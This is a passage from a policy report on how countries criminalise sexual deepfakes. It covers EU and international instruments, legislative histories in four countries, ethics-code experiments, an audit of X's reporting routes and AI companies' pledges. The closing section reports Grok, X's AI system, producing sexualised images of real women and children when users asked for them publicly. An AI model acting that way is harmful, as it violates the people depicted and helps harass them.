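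Member states have until 14 June 2027 to comply with the directive. Until a state changes its code, prosecutors cannot charge anyone under the directive, because the Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself make anyone criminally liable. If a state misses the deadline, the Commission can take it to that court, which can impose a financial penalty.

With about six months left before the directive's deadline, national laws still differ widely. Dutch law already goes further than the directive requires, while Italy's 2025 offence may be too narrow because it excludes obvious fakes.

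### Two treaties

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. It was the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Governments that join promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the convention defines no crime. By June 2026 it had 20 signatories and the EU had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect.

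Article 16 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires each party to make it a crime to distribute an intimate image without the consent of the person in it. A party may limit the offence to people who intend harm. The treaty takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, and even then a prosecutor would need a national statute to bring a charge.

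It is also unclear whether Article 16 covers deepfakes. It applies to visual recordings made by any means, which suggests a broad reading. But the recording must have been private when it was made, and the person shown must still have a reasonable expectation of privacy. These conditions fit a leaked photograph better than the output of a nudification app, which often starts from a public portrait and shows a private scene that never took place.

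### The Council of Europe's work on deepfakes and crime

A Council of Europe committee on criminal law also has a mandate to draft an international instrument on AI and criminal liability. Its working group first considered AI in criminal law as a whole. In December 2025 it concluded that the subject was too broad for a legal instrument and narrowed its work to deepfakes, the issue that most concerned member states. General AI policies may therefore name so few offences for a fairly innocent reason, since even criminal law specialists could not draft rules on AI crime in general.

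Peralta Gutiérrez, a judge, and the committee's secretariat wrote the group's February 2026 discussion paper, which sets out how 16 of the group's 19 national delegations answered a questionnaire on what a possible instrument should contain.

| Use of deepfakes | States that wanted an instrument to cover it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Sexual content without consent | 12 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 12 |
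| Grooming children or human trafficking | 10 |
| Fraud and impersonation | 10 |
| Fabricating evidence in criminal proceedings | 10 |
| Serious harm to a person's honour or reputation | 8 |
| Misleading the public about elections, public order or security | 8 |

Support was strongest for action on sexual deepfakes. But the question specified an intention to cause harm or obtain a benefit, so the twelve states did not necessarily support an offence based on lack of consent alone. Ten states wanted provisions on criminal liability, but only four wanted provisions on cooperation with platforms.

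Twelve states backed an instrument on deepfakes and criminal law, Germany and the United Kingdom opposed one, and two states did not answer. Eleven states would accept a non-binding recommendation, four would accept an additional protocol to an existing treaty, and three a convention; states could name more than one form.

The Dutch delegation pointed to its country's technology-neutral offences. It also believed that the UN convention already covers the relevant conduct, though this relies on a generous reading of Article 16. It wanted proof of a gap before supporting anything more than a recommendation.

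Norway saw no urgent need for a new instrument and feared duplicating existing ones. It considered deepfakes too narrow a subject for a convention, which could also take years to enter into force. It argued that a recommendation could make it easier to work with platforms and help European countries agree on good practice.

The British delegation called the misuse of deepfakes an important issue but saw no need for a new instrument. It disputed that member states had reached a consensus on the subject and pointed to existing texts, including the AI convention and the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention.

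None of the three argued that sexual deepfakes should go unpunished, and the Netherlands and England had already made it an offence to create them. A government can evidently resist an international text on deepfakes while having strict criminal law at home.

#### Reported cases and national laws

Peralta Gutiérrez also writes that half of the member states that responded to a 2025 survey reported court cases or investigations involving crimes committed with the help of AI. Of the reported offences, 77 per cent involved sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. By late 2025, 27 states had responded, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC) holds its 88th plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2025).

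These figures depend on what officials knew and chose to report, and they combine adult and child victims, so they do not measure how common deepfakes of adults are. But they weaken the argument that justice ministries had not noticed the problem. In one case in Almendralejo, Spain, minors used an app to make fake nude images of girls from photographs on social media. The courts convicted them, although it was unclear whether the images fitted existing definitions of pornography.

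The paper's survey of national laws is partly out of date. It describes Australia's federal offence as a proposal and Italy's AI offences as a bill, though both countries had already passed these laws. Its account of the AI Act predates the nudification ban.

#### The draft recommendation

The working group confirmed by a majority on 20 February that it would write a recommendation. In May it examined a first draft and widened the scope from sexually explicit images to intimate ones. It also agreed that the preamble should mention the disproportionate effect of deepfakes on women and girls. The outline in Peralta Gutiérrez's paper is more specific than most AI strategies, because it would encourage states to ensure that their criminal law deals adequately with sexual deepfakes of identifiable people.

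### Whom each instrument binds

The planned recommendation is included for comparison, as the only text in the table that is soft law.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | The government, and companies through a duty to cooperate | The government, by guidance and advice | None for private parties |
| EU AI Act, labelling and marking | Providers and professional deployers | National authorities and the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
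| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Providers and professional deployers | National authorities, the AI Office and the Commission | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and other intermediaries | The Commission for the largest, national regulators for the rest | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal rule | Platforms that host users' posts | Federal Trade Commission | Civil penalties |
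| UK Online Safety Act, duties on illegal content | Platforms and search services | Ofcom | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Directive (EU) 2024/1385 | EU member states | The Commission and the Court of Justice | Financial penalties on the state |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Parties that ratify it, once it is in force | The parties, through reporting and meetings | None |
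| UN Convention against Cybercrime | States that ratify it, once it is in force | The parties, through reporting and meetings | None on the state; national courts punish offenders under national law |
| Planned Council of Europe recommendation | Nobody | Nobody | None |

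## Legislative histories: what led from general policy to a named offence

The histories of the bills on sexual deepfakes in England and Wales and in South Korea contain little evidence that AI strategies or ethical principles led to the offences, such as a minister citing the strategy. The offences grew out of work on sexual crime, while other officials wrote AI policy. Italy is the exception, because its offence is part of a general AI law. India has AI guidelines and strict rules for platforms, but no offence written for deepfakes.

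### England and Wales

Before 2023, police and prosecutors used laws on harassment, stalking and malicious communications to deal with deepfakes of adults. Reece-Greenhalgh writes that this worked only intermittently, so many campaigners began to ask for specific sexual offences. They pointed out that people who found such images of themselves felt physically violated and often compared the experience to a sexual assault.

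In June 2019 ministers asked the Law Commission to review the law on taking, making and sharing intimate images. The commission reported in July 2022. Parliament based the sharing and threat offences in the Online Safety Act of October 2023 on the commission's proposals.

The commission advised against an offence of making an intimate image, though it accepted that this "may be disappointing" to victims. Reece-Greenhalgh interprets its reasoning as being that harm arises only when somebody publishes the image or the victim fears that they will. The commission itself wrote, more cautiously, that a sharing offence could deal with the "most harmful consequences", which allows that making an image may cause some harm by itself.

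A month after the report, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run and modify on their own computers. Nudification apps already existed in 2022, but making a convincing fake soon became much easier, and the case for not criminalising it became harder to defend.

British AI policy played little part in this history. The National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan, concentrated on investment, skills and the regulation of a growing industry. A government white paper on AI regulation, published in March 2023, gave deepfake pornography as an example of a risk to human rights, but the Law Commission had already recommended the sharing offence, so the white paper cannot have prompted it.

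The creation offence took longer and had more sponsors. In April 2024 the Conservative government announced a version that depended on the maker's motive, but the bill lapsed when the prime minister called a general election. In its manifesto for that election, Labour promised in a single sentence to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. That sentence is the closest a general statement on AI came to producing the English offence, although a party manifesto is not a national AI strategy.

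After Labour won the election, Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced her own bill in September 2024 for an offence of creating sexual deepfakes without consent. The Lords debated it on 13 December. On 7 January 2025, the Ministry of Justice announced that the government would introduce its own offence. On 13 January, the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which dealt mainly with computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services.

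Ministers first intended to put the offence in the Crime and Policing Bill. According to Reece-Greenhalgh, they moved it to a data bill because that bill was already before the Lords. The Ministry of Justice had proposed the offence, and the clause amended the Sexual Offences Act. But the data bill belonged to the technology department, which is also responsible for AI policy, so the statute could give the impression that the offence came from that department.

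Parliament debated the clause as it would any other proposed offence. While the bill was still in progress, Reece-Greenhalgh reported that attempts to add a defence or rule out prison had failed. The final Act, however, included a "reasonable excuse" defence.

The bill became law in June 2025, but the offence did not take effect until 6 February 2026. In *The legal response to AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, two barristers at Doughty Street Chambers explained in early 2026 that ministers still had to make secondary legislation to bring it into force. They were unsure whether the government would do that or write a parallel offence. The scandal over sexualised images made with Grok was then at its height. The scandal may well have ended the delay, but it did not lead to the offence itself, which Parliament had passed seven months earlier.

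### South Korea

South Korea's government published a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in December 2019. The science ministry led the work. Most of the strategy's 100 tasks concerned chips, data, start-ups, training and public services, and one part covered ethics and harmful side effects. Less than three months later, the National Assembly made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes. The timing alone does not show that the strategy led to the law.

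The pressure came from a scandal on the messaging app Telegram, known as the Nth Room case. Operators of chat rooms had blackmailed women and girls into making sexual images of themselves and sold access to the images. Two student journalists got into the rooms and reported what they saw. By February 2020, 100,000 people had signed a petition to the National Assembly for tougher action, enough to require a committee to consider it.

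On 5 March the Assembly passed an amendment on deepfakes. Campaigners were dissatisfied because most of the images in the scandal were real. Police arrested the operator of the most notorious room later that month. By the end of April legislators had passed further amendments, including a ban on possessing or viewing real sexual images filmed or shared illegally.

The 2020 offence of creating a deepfake applied only to people who meant to distribute it. In committee, some legislators and officials had doubted whether the law should punish a person who made one for private viewing. English law reformers considered the same question at the time and reached a similar answer.

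A second Telegram scandal led South Korea to broaden its law on sexual deepfakes. In August 2024 students and journalists exposed chat rooms that traded deepfakes of schoolgirls, teachers and university students, often sorted by school. On 26 September the National Assembly voted to remove the requirement to prove intent to distribute, and to make possession and viewing crimes. The changes took effect on 16 October, less than two months after the story broke.

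Legislators could act that quickly partly because they only had to widen an existing offence. They could also copy the rule on possession from the law on real images. England had no equivalent in its law on images of adults.

The same Assembly passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, three months after it widened the deepfake offence. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry, places duties on companies whose systems have a high impact on people's lives or safety, and requires businesses to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for real. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

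The labelling duty does not apply to a pupil who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, because the pupil is not an AI business. Legislators had just addressed such conduct in a different statute, so they are unlikely to have overlooked it. They treated sexual deepfakes as a sexual crime and AI as an industry. This fits the explanation that general AI policies omit offences because governments divide the work between departments.

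### Italy

Italy's general AI law, unlike Korea's, added new provisions to the penal code. Law 132 of 23 September 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) took effect on 10 October. Its opening principles promote the "correct, transparent and responsible" use of AI with human beings at the centre. It then covers health care, work, public administration and the courts, and includes rules on the national AI strategy. The additions to the penal code are in a single article on criminal law near the end.

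#### The wording of the offence

The new article 612-quater punishes the "unlawful dissemination of content generated or altered with artificial intelligence systems". A prosecutor has to prove that the accused handed over, published or otherwise spread images, videos or voices falsified or altered with AI, and that the person affected did not consent. The prosecutor must also prove unjust harm and a risk of misleading people.

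The penalty is one to five years in prison, according to Mondo Internazionale's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law*. In most cases prosecutors can act only if the victim files a complaint. They can proceed without one if, for example, the victim could not protect themselves because of age or illness.

The article does not mention sex. It covers fake nudes, invented speeches by politicians and cloned voices alike, if the other conditions are met. The law also allows a longer sentence for any crime in which the offender used AI insidiously or in a way that made it harder for the victim to defend themselves.

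An older Italian offence, from 2019, punishes the leaking of real pictures slightly more severely. It carries one to six years in prison and a fine of €5,000 to €15,000, according to a bill published by the Camera dei deputati (2025), the lower house of parliament. The bill's sponsors argued that existing laws did not fully cover people who produce generated content or share it in an organised way.

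#### How the offence got into an AI law

Italy's cabinet approved the AI bill in April 2024, on a joint proposal from Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio. The bill included the deepfake offence from the start. Nordio's involvement probably explains much of why Italy differed from other countries, since a bill from the technology department alone would have been unlikely to amend the penal code. The EU had also just agreed its AI Act, so Italy needed a national law to go with it, which was a convenient occasion to add offences.

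The government published its AI strategy for 2024 to 2026 in July, three months after the cabinet approved the bill. The strategy covers research, public administration, business and training. An earlier strategy, from November 2021, had similar priorities, so neither is a plausible source of the offence.

In August 2025, Italians learned of a Facebook group in which thousands of men shared intimate pictures of their wives and partners, and of a website that carried doctored photographs of well-known women, including Meloni. The Senate gave the AI bill its final approval on 17 September. The outcry may have helped the bill pass, but the offence had already been in it for more than a year.

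In 2020, when Meloni was a member of parliament, somebody put her face on performers in pornographic videos and posted them on an American adult site. Her claim for damages made the news in March 2024, a month before the cabinet approved the bill. There is no direct evidence that the case influenced the drafting, but the head of the government already knew about sexual deepfakes from personal experience and did not need an AI strategy to learn of them.

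#### The first cases

The trial over the videos of Meloni is still going on in Sassari, Sardinia, and the judge is due to give a verdict in January 2027. *Deepfake hot con il volto di Giorgia Meloni* (Caputo, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the prosecutor asked for a two-month sentence for a 43-year-old man. Police had traced him through the IP address and username behind the uploads. Meloni is seeking €150,000, which she intends to donate to efforts to combat violence against women.

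The charge is defamation, because the new offence did not exist in 2020 and the legality principle bars applying it to earlier conduct. The prosecutor requested a sentence one-sixth of the minimum under the 2025 law. Even for a video posted today, the defence could argue that it could not mislead anyone, because nobody would believe a prime minister had made a pornographic film.

In a more ordinary case from June 2026, the Carabinieri, one of Italy's national police forces, reported a 31-year-old man to prosecutors for using AI to make a fake nude image of a young woman and posting it online, according to Zazoom's *Spoglia una ragazza con l’intelligenza artificiale e posta la foto sui social* (2026). Article 612-quater would apply if the image was convincing and he posted it after the law took effect, but not if he had kept it to himself.

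Some legislators proposed closing that gap one day before the AI law took effect. Senato della Repubblica's *Modifica al codice penale in materia di contrasto alla realizzazione o diffusione* (2025) records a Senate bill of 9 October 2025 that would cover making AI-altered content without consent as well as spreading it. In March 2026 the bill was still waiting for the Senate to assign it to a committee.

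### India

India's first AI strategy, which the government think tank NITI Aayog published in 2018, set priorities in health care, farming, education, cities and transport. Deepfakes became a national issue in November 2023, when a video circulated showing the face of the actress Rashmika Mandanna on another woman's body. The police opened a case under existing laws on forgery, identity theft and privacy, and the government reminded platforms of their duties.

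Parliament was replacing the country's colonial-era penal code at the time. It passed the new code in December 2023, a few weeks after the Mandanna video, without an offence on deepfakes. The drafting was almost finished by then, which makes the omission easier to understand. Still, a famous victim, public anger and a criminal bill already before parliament did not lead to a named offence.

Section 67A of India's Information Technology Act punishes some people who share sexual deepfakes. It carries up to five years in prison, on a first conviction, for publishing or transmitting sexually explicit material electronically. The offence applies whether or not the woman in the picture consented, and it protects public decency more than it protects her. It does not cover someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it, because that person has not published or transmitted anything.

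#### The guidelines and the platform rules

India's electronics and IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, with seven principles and recommendations in six areas. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that in December the government told the upper house of parliament it could rely on existing laws and industry regulators. It saw no need at that stage for a single law covering all sectors. The harms it named included bias, discrimination, exclusion and a lack of transparency, which are similar to the main themes of AI strategies elsewhere.

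Two months later the government tightened the rules for online platforms, giving them three hours to remove AI-generated content after a court or a competent authority flags it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). It did this under the Information Technology Act, so it did not need a new statute. The rules are binding and much stricter than the guidelines, but their duties fall on platforms, so the man who made the picture can still post it on another site after one removes it.

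#### The promised law

In 2026 the government changed its mind about legislation. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said that new rules under existing laws had dealt adequately with the first concerns about AI, such as deepfakes. He added, "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister, went further on 8 October and promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety and deepfakes among its main subjects. On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now justified a law. EconoTimes notes that he did not explain the change.

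The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models. India has therefore not yet published a proposal that would settle whether the planned law will contain an offence, or whether it will treat sexual deepfakes separately from other fakes.

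Vaishnaw's remarks in October give some reason for doubt. He called deepfakes a "nuisance", complained that people believe them and draw the wrong conclusions, and wanted industry to take the main responsibility. A law based on these views would probably focus on labels, detection and platforms.

### What set the legislation going

| Legislation | AI policy at the time | What prompted it | Who led | Time taken |
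|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, sharing (2023) | Strategy on investment and skills | Campaigns and a Law Commission review | Ministry of Justice | Just over four years from the start of the review |
| England and Wales, creation (2025) | White paper that mentioned deepfake pornography as a risk | Campaigns, a manifesto promise and a private bill | Ministry of Justice | Five months from announcement to Act, and nearly eight more to take effect |
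| South Korea (2020) | Strategy on industry, skills and public services | Telegram scandal and a petition | National Assembly | Under a month after the petition reached its target |
| South Korea (2024) | AI Basic Act in preparation | Second Telegram scandal | National Assembly | About a month from scandal to vote |
| Italy (2025) | Strategy on research, business and training | The government's own AI bill | Prime minister and justice minister | 17 months from cabinet to final vote |
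| India (no named offence) | Guidelines that relied on existing law | Celebrity deepfake in 2023, followed by platform rules | IT ministry | No proposal yet |

No national AI strategy started the legislation in any of these countries. Scandals mainly affected how quickly it passed. South Korea acted within weeks because the public was angry, while the English sharing offence went through a review, a consultation and a long parliamentary process. A scandal does not always lead to a new crime, and in India public anger led to pressure on platforms instead.

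Italy is the best evidence for the theory that soft law develops into statute. The principles at the start of the Italian law closely follow the European ethics debate, so principles of the kind that began as voluntary guidance did become part of a statute. But those principles do not define the deepfake offence, which the government wrote alongside them in a separate chapter that amends the penal code.

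Campaigners had been demanding offences against image-based sexual abuse since the early 2010s, before most AI ethics declarations existed, and their demands can explain why ministers legislated without any influence from the declarations. Years of soft-law declarations about dignity and trustworthy AI may still have made ministers readier to act, even if nobody mentioned them when presenting a bill. The Labour manifesto suggests that politicians do sometimes think of AI safety and sexual deepfakes together.

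There is also little support for the opposite claim, that soft law delays statutes. In England, the best-documented cause of delay was the Law Commission's advice, which came from criminal law specialists and was unrelated to voluntary AI codes. India's government cited its guidelines and existing laws when it rejected a general AI law in December 2025, but the lack of a general AI law does not explain why Indian victims have no sexual deepfake offence to rely on, because such a law need not contain one. South Korea's general AI law, for example, does not.

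### How the route affects the offence

A government's starting point seems to affect what it prohibits. English ministers and Korean legislators started from sexual crime, and their offences now depend on whether the person depicted agreed, so even an obvious fake can count. Italy started from AI, and its offence requires that the fake be capable of deceiving people. The Indian minister also starts from AI and describes the danger as deception.

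People who work on AI policy see a sexual deepfake as false information, like a fake speech or a cloned voice, while people who work on sexual offences see it as similar to voyeurism or a leaked private picture. The second view suits victims better, since labelling an image as AI-generated does little for them.

The AI route also has an advantage, because Italy's offence covers fake voices, which the English offences do not, and damaging fakes that are not sexual. A country could combine the two approaches by amending its sexual offences and adding a general offence of harmful deception. However, the contrast between the approaches is based on very few countries, and Texas does not fit it neatly, because its offence was specifically about sexual deepfakes but required intent to deceive.

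### The limits of four cases

These four histories can refute sweeping claims, but they cannot show how often each route occurs. Italy shows that a general AI law can contain a crime, and South Korea shows that a government can punish people who make deepfakes before it settles its AI policy. Three of the four countries have an offence that clearly covers deepfakes, and studying mainly successes tends to lead people to overrate whatever preceded them. Countries that had a scandal and did nothing would be just as informative, but they leave fewer documents.

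The selection also leaves out other routes. Denmark, for example, has prepared changes to its copyright rules to give people more control over AI imitations of their face and voice, according to Bailie.

Canada could be a better test of the soft-law theory, because its strategy promises legal tools and the country has no creation offence yet. If the government now introduces one and presents it as carrying out the strategy, Canada will have done what none of the four countries did. If the justice minister instead introduces the offence after a school scandal, the strategy will have played no part there either.

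## Experiments and audits: whether ethics codes, pledges and platform rules are kept

Where the criminal law has gaps, or works too slowly to stop a picture spreading, victims depend on developers, AI companies and platforms to follow their own rules. In two experiments, showing an ethics code to software developers and students made no measurable difference to their decisions. Public evidence is available for only about half of what AI companies pledged to the White House in 2023. X ignored reports that nude deepfakes broke its own rules, but removed identical pictures within about a day when the reports alleged a breach of copyright.

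### Ethics codes and developers' decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and revised it in 2018. The ACM says the code is "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose.

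The experiment's participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who were asked to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. Seventy-eight of them, chosen at random, read that the ACM code of ethics was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

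All participants then considered 11 scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had described in an online forum. The scenarios involved issues such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and reporting wrongdoing. For each scenario, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The ethics code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In some scenarios, there was little room for a difference. When the choice was between copying company code onto a personal drive and staying late at the office, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the ethics code chose to stay late, as did 27 of the 29 who had.

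Other scenarios divided people more. In one about collecting users' data, 52 per cent of the students who saw the code chose one of the two options, against 35 per cent of those who did not, and the professionals differed in the same direction. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance in such small groups, though McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have found a modest real effect. They also acknowledge that they measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

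Another limitation is that the comparison group had also read that their employer cared about ethics. The experiment therefore shows that a specific code added nothing detectable to a general appeal, but it does not show that appeals to ethics have no effect. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, though others found no difference.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while the other students were significantly more willing. Perhaps knowing what happened to Volkswagen, which had paid about $30 billion by then, influenced them more than a list of principles. But the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ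 in other ways.

A later randomised trial reached the same main result. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) gave some of 225 IT students and professionals a multimedia version of the 2018 ACM code. It had no measurable effect on their answers to ethical dilemmas or to questions about their own morals. The researchers call this way of presenting the code passive exposure and suggest testing more active methods.

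These experiments bear on sexual deepfakes only indirectly. An ethics code might come up when a developer at an ordinary software company has to decide whether an image editor should refuse to undress people. It is much less likely to come up at a firm whose whole business is nudification, and the firm's customers will probably never read it.

### The audit of X

An audit can test behaviour instead of intentions. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit in which researchers posted nude deepfakes on X and reported them through either X's own policy or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). X's policy forbids posting intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and calls for the immediate and permanent suspension of whoever first posts them. The DMCA, an American law, requires platforms to act promptly on valid copyright complaints.

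The audit had five steps.

1. The researchers used AI to make five realistic nude pictures of women who did not exist. They checked each face with facial recognition software and reverse image searches to make sure that it did not resemble a real person.
2. They set up ten new accounts on X, and each account posted all five pictures, with hashtags common on pornographic posts. This gave them 50 posts.
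3. They waited at least ten days, which gave X time to find the pictures by itself.
4. Posing as the women in the pictures, they reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity. About a week later they reported the other 25 as copyright violations. The first message began "This is a photo of me" and the second "I own the copyright to this photo". Both added that the woman did not consent to the posting and wanted the picture removed immediately.
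5. They watched the posts for three weeks.

| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as a copyright violation |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures reported | 25 | 25 |
| Pictures removed within 21 days | 0 | 25 |
| Time to removal | Not removed | 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average |
| Consequences for the posting accounts | None | Temporary suspension of all five |

The researchers received no reply to their nudity reports, and X did not notify the accounts that had posted the pictures. X allows consensual adult nudity, so its moderators cannot tell from a picture alone whether it breaks the rules. That would explain some wrong decisions or requests for more information, but not X's failure to respond for three weeks.

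The difference between the routes is too large to be due to chance, although the removals in the table were not all independent. X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals probably reflect about five decisions. Popularity is also unlikely to explain the difference, since the posts in both groups averaged only about eight views.

The copyright complaints contained more detail than the other reports, because they have to include a name, a street address, a link to the original and a formal legal statement. When the researchers tried a shorter copyright message in a trial run, X asked for more information before acting. Some of the difference in outcomes may therefore come from the extra detail, which gave moderators more to rely on. The audit also tested one platform at one time, using only pictures of young white women.

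#### What the copyright result means for victims

A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks a civil claim for damages from the copyright owner, but nobody in the audit threatened X or its users with prosecution. The result is therefore evidence that a platform acts when inaction could cost it money. The audit did not test whether the threat of prison would stop someone from making the picture.

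Copyright is also a poor remedy for most victims. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the DMCA exists to protect copyright holders. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman may be able to complain about a fake based on her own selfie, but not about one based on a picture that a colleague took. X also passes the complainant's details, including her name and address, to the person who posted the image, which could endanger a woman whose abuser is a stranger.

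A criminal offence can still put indirect pressure on platforms in countries such as Britain, where platforms' duties depend on what counts as a crime. The copyright audit could not test that effect.

### Reporting since the removal duty of May 2026

American platforms can now be penalised for ignoring these reports, because the 48-hour removal rule took effect on 19 May 2026. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the University of Michigan article *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026). Qiwei Li, the audit's lead author and a doctoral student at Michigan, told the university that legal pressure works but platform goodwill doesn't.

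Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* tested the first part of that prediction. The news outlet checked 16 apps and platforms for reporting forms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option to report content under the new Act.

Some of the forms were hard to find or use. On Bluesky, a victim needed an account to report a deepfake and had to look under "Adult content". A student's review cited by Indicator found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms further down in search results.

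But a form shows only that a platform can receive a report. X also had a form in 2024, and it removed nothing reported through it. Testing whether the duty works would require repeating the audit and recording how many pictures the platform removes within 48 hours, whether it also removes copies, and how many lawful pictures it removes by mistake.

Enforcement may also vary between companies. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, may face few consequences even if they don't comply with the law. She also expects the threat of large fines to make other platforms remove too much, including consensual material by sex workers.

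Even full compliance would leave victims to search for the pictures, document them, report them and start again when they reappear elsewhere. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) studied how victims report such abuse and concluded that the way platforms are organised adds to the harm.

### Pledges by AI companies

Removal rules apply once a picture is online. AI companies could prevent many of these pictures by building models that refuse to make them, and several have promised to work towards that. How far they keep such promises is hard to measure, because the promises are often vague and the companies themselves hold the evidence.

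The most detailed assessment covers an earlier set of general promises, the eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple made the same commitments in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024.

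The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had not agreed to publish what they did on most of the commitments, and some have good reasons to keep security measures secret. A few commitments also made little sense for the firms that signed them, such as protecting model weights at a company that hardly develops models. A high score relies on what the company wrote about itself, so it does not prove that the promise was kept either. It also cannot show whether the company would have done the same without a pledge.

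The 30 questions include one on whether a company takes steps to protect children, but none on intimate images of adults. Two concern watermarks or other records of origin for pictures and sound, which might help the police trace a fake but would not prevent one. A company could therefore have scored 100 per cent even if its image generator made fake nude images of real adults on request.

#### The 2024 pledges on image-based sexual abuse

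The Biden administration obtained more specific promises on 12 September 2024. The White House's *New Private Sector Voluntary Commitments to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) lists three for AI developers and data providers:

- Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly and safeguard it from image-based sexual abuse.
- The same companies, apart from Common Crawl, promised to test their models repeatedly so that they would not produce such images.
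- Those five also promised to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

Among the other companies, Cash App and Square said they were curbing payment services for companies that produce or publish the material. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, had banned tools designed to make fake intimate images without consent. Snap promised to strengthen its reporting processes.

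Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, fit each company's role and be open to public checking. They did not score these pledges, but they note that the pledges follow some of these recommendations. Giving developers and payment firms different tasks is better than asking every company for the same thing. But the promise on nude training images is not precise. Each company decides when removal is appropriate, so an outside auditor could hardly ever show that a company had broken the promise.

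Twenty months after Snap made its pledge, Indicator could not find an option in the app specifically for reporting deepfakes, although it counted Snap among the platforms with some way to report them. Snap may have improved its process in other ways, but the pledge had not led to a clear option in the app by the time the law required a reporting process.

The bigger weakness of voluntary pledges is that companies can decline to make them. Neither X nor xAI, the developer of Grok, was on the White House's 2024 list, and xAI was also not among the 16 companies that made the earlier pledges. Full compliance by every signatory would not have prevented what happened on X in December 2025.

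### Grok and the image-editing release

xAI introduced Grok in 2023 and built it into X in December 2024. Users can address Grok publicly in a conversation, and its answer appears below their post for others to read. People mostly use it this way to look up information, check facts and argue.

In December 2025, xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images. Before that, someone who wanted to publish a sexual deepfake usually had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the fake in private and then post it. On X, a user could now reply to a woman's photograph with a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same conversation. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that this combined production and distribution in a single act. The woman could also see the request and the result, so users could make public requests to harass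 her as well as to obtain a picture.

On 7 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Grok was producing thousands of undressed images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it generated millions of sexualised images of real people, including children, in the weeks after the release. "Sexualised" is a broader term than "nude", so not all of these images met the legal definitions of an intimate image.

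On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said it had introduced technical measures to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

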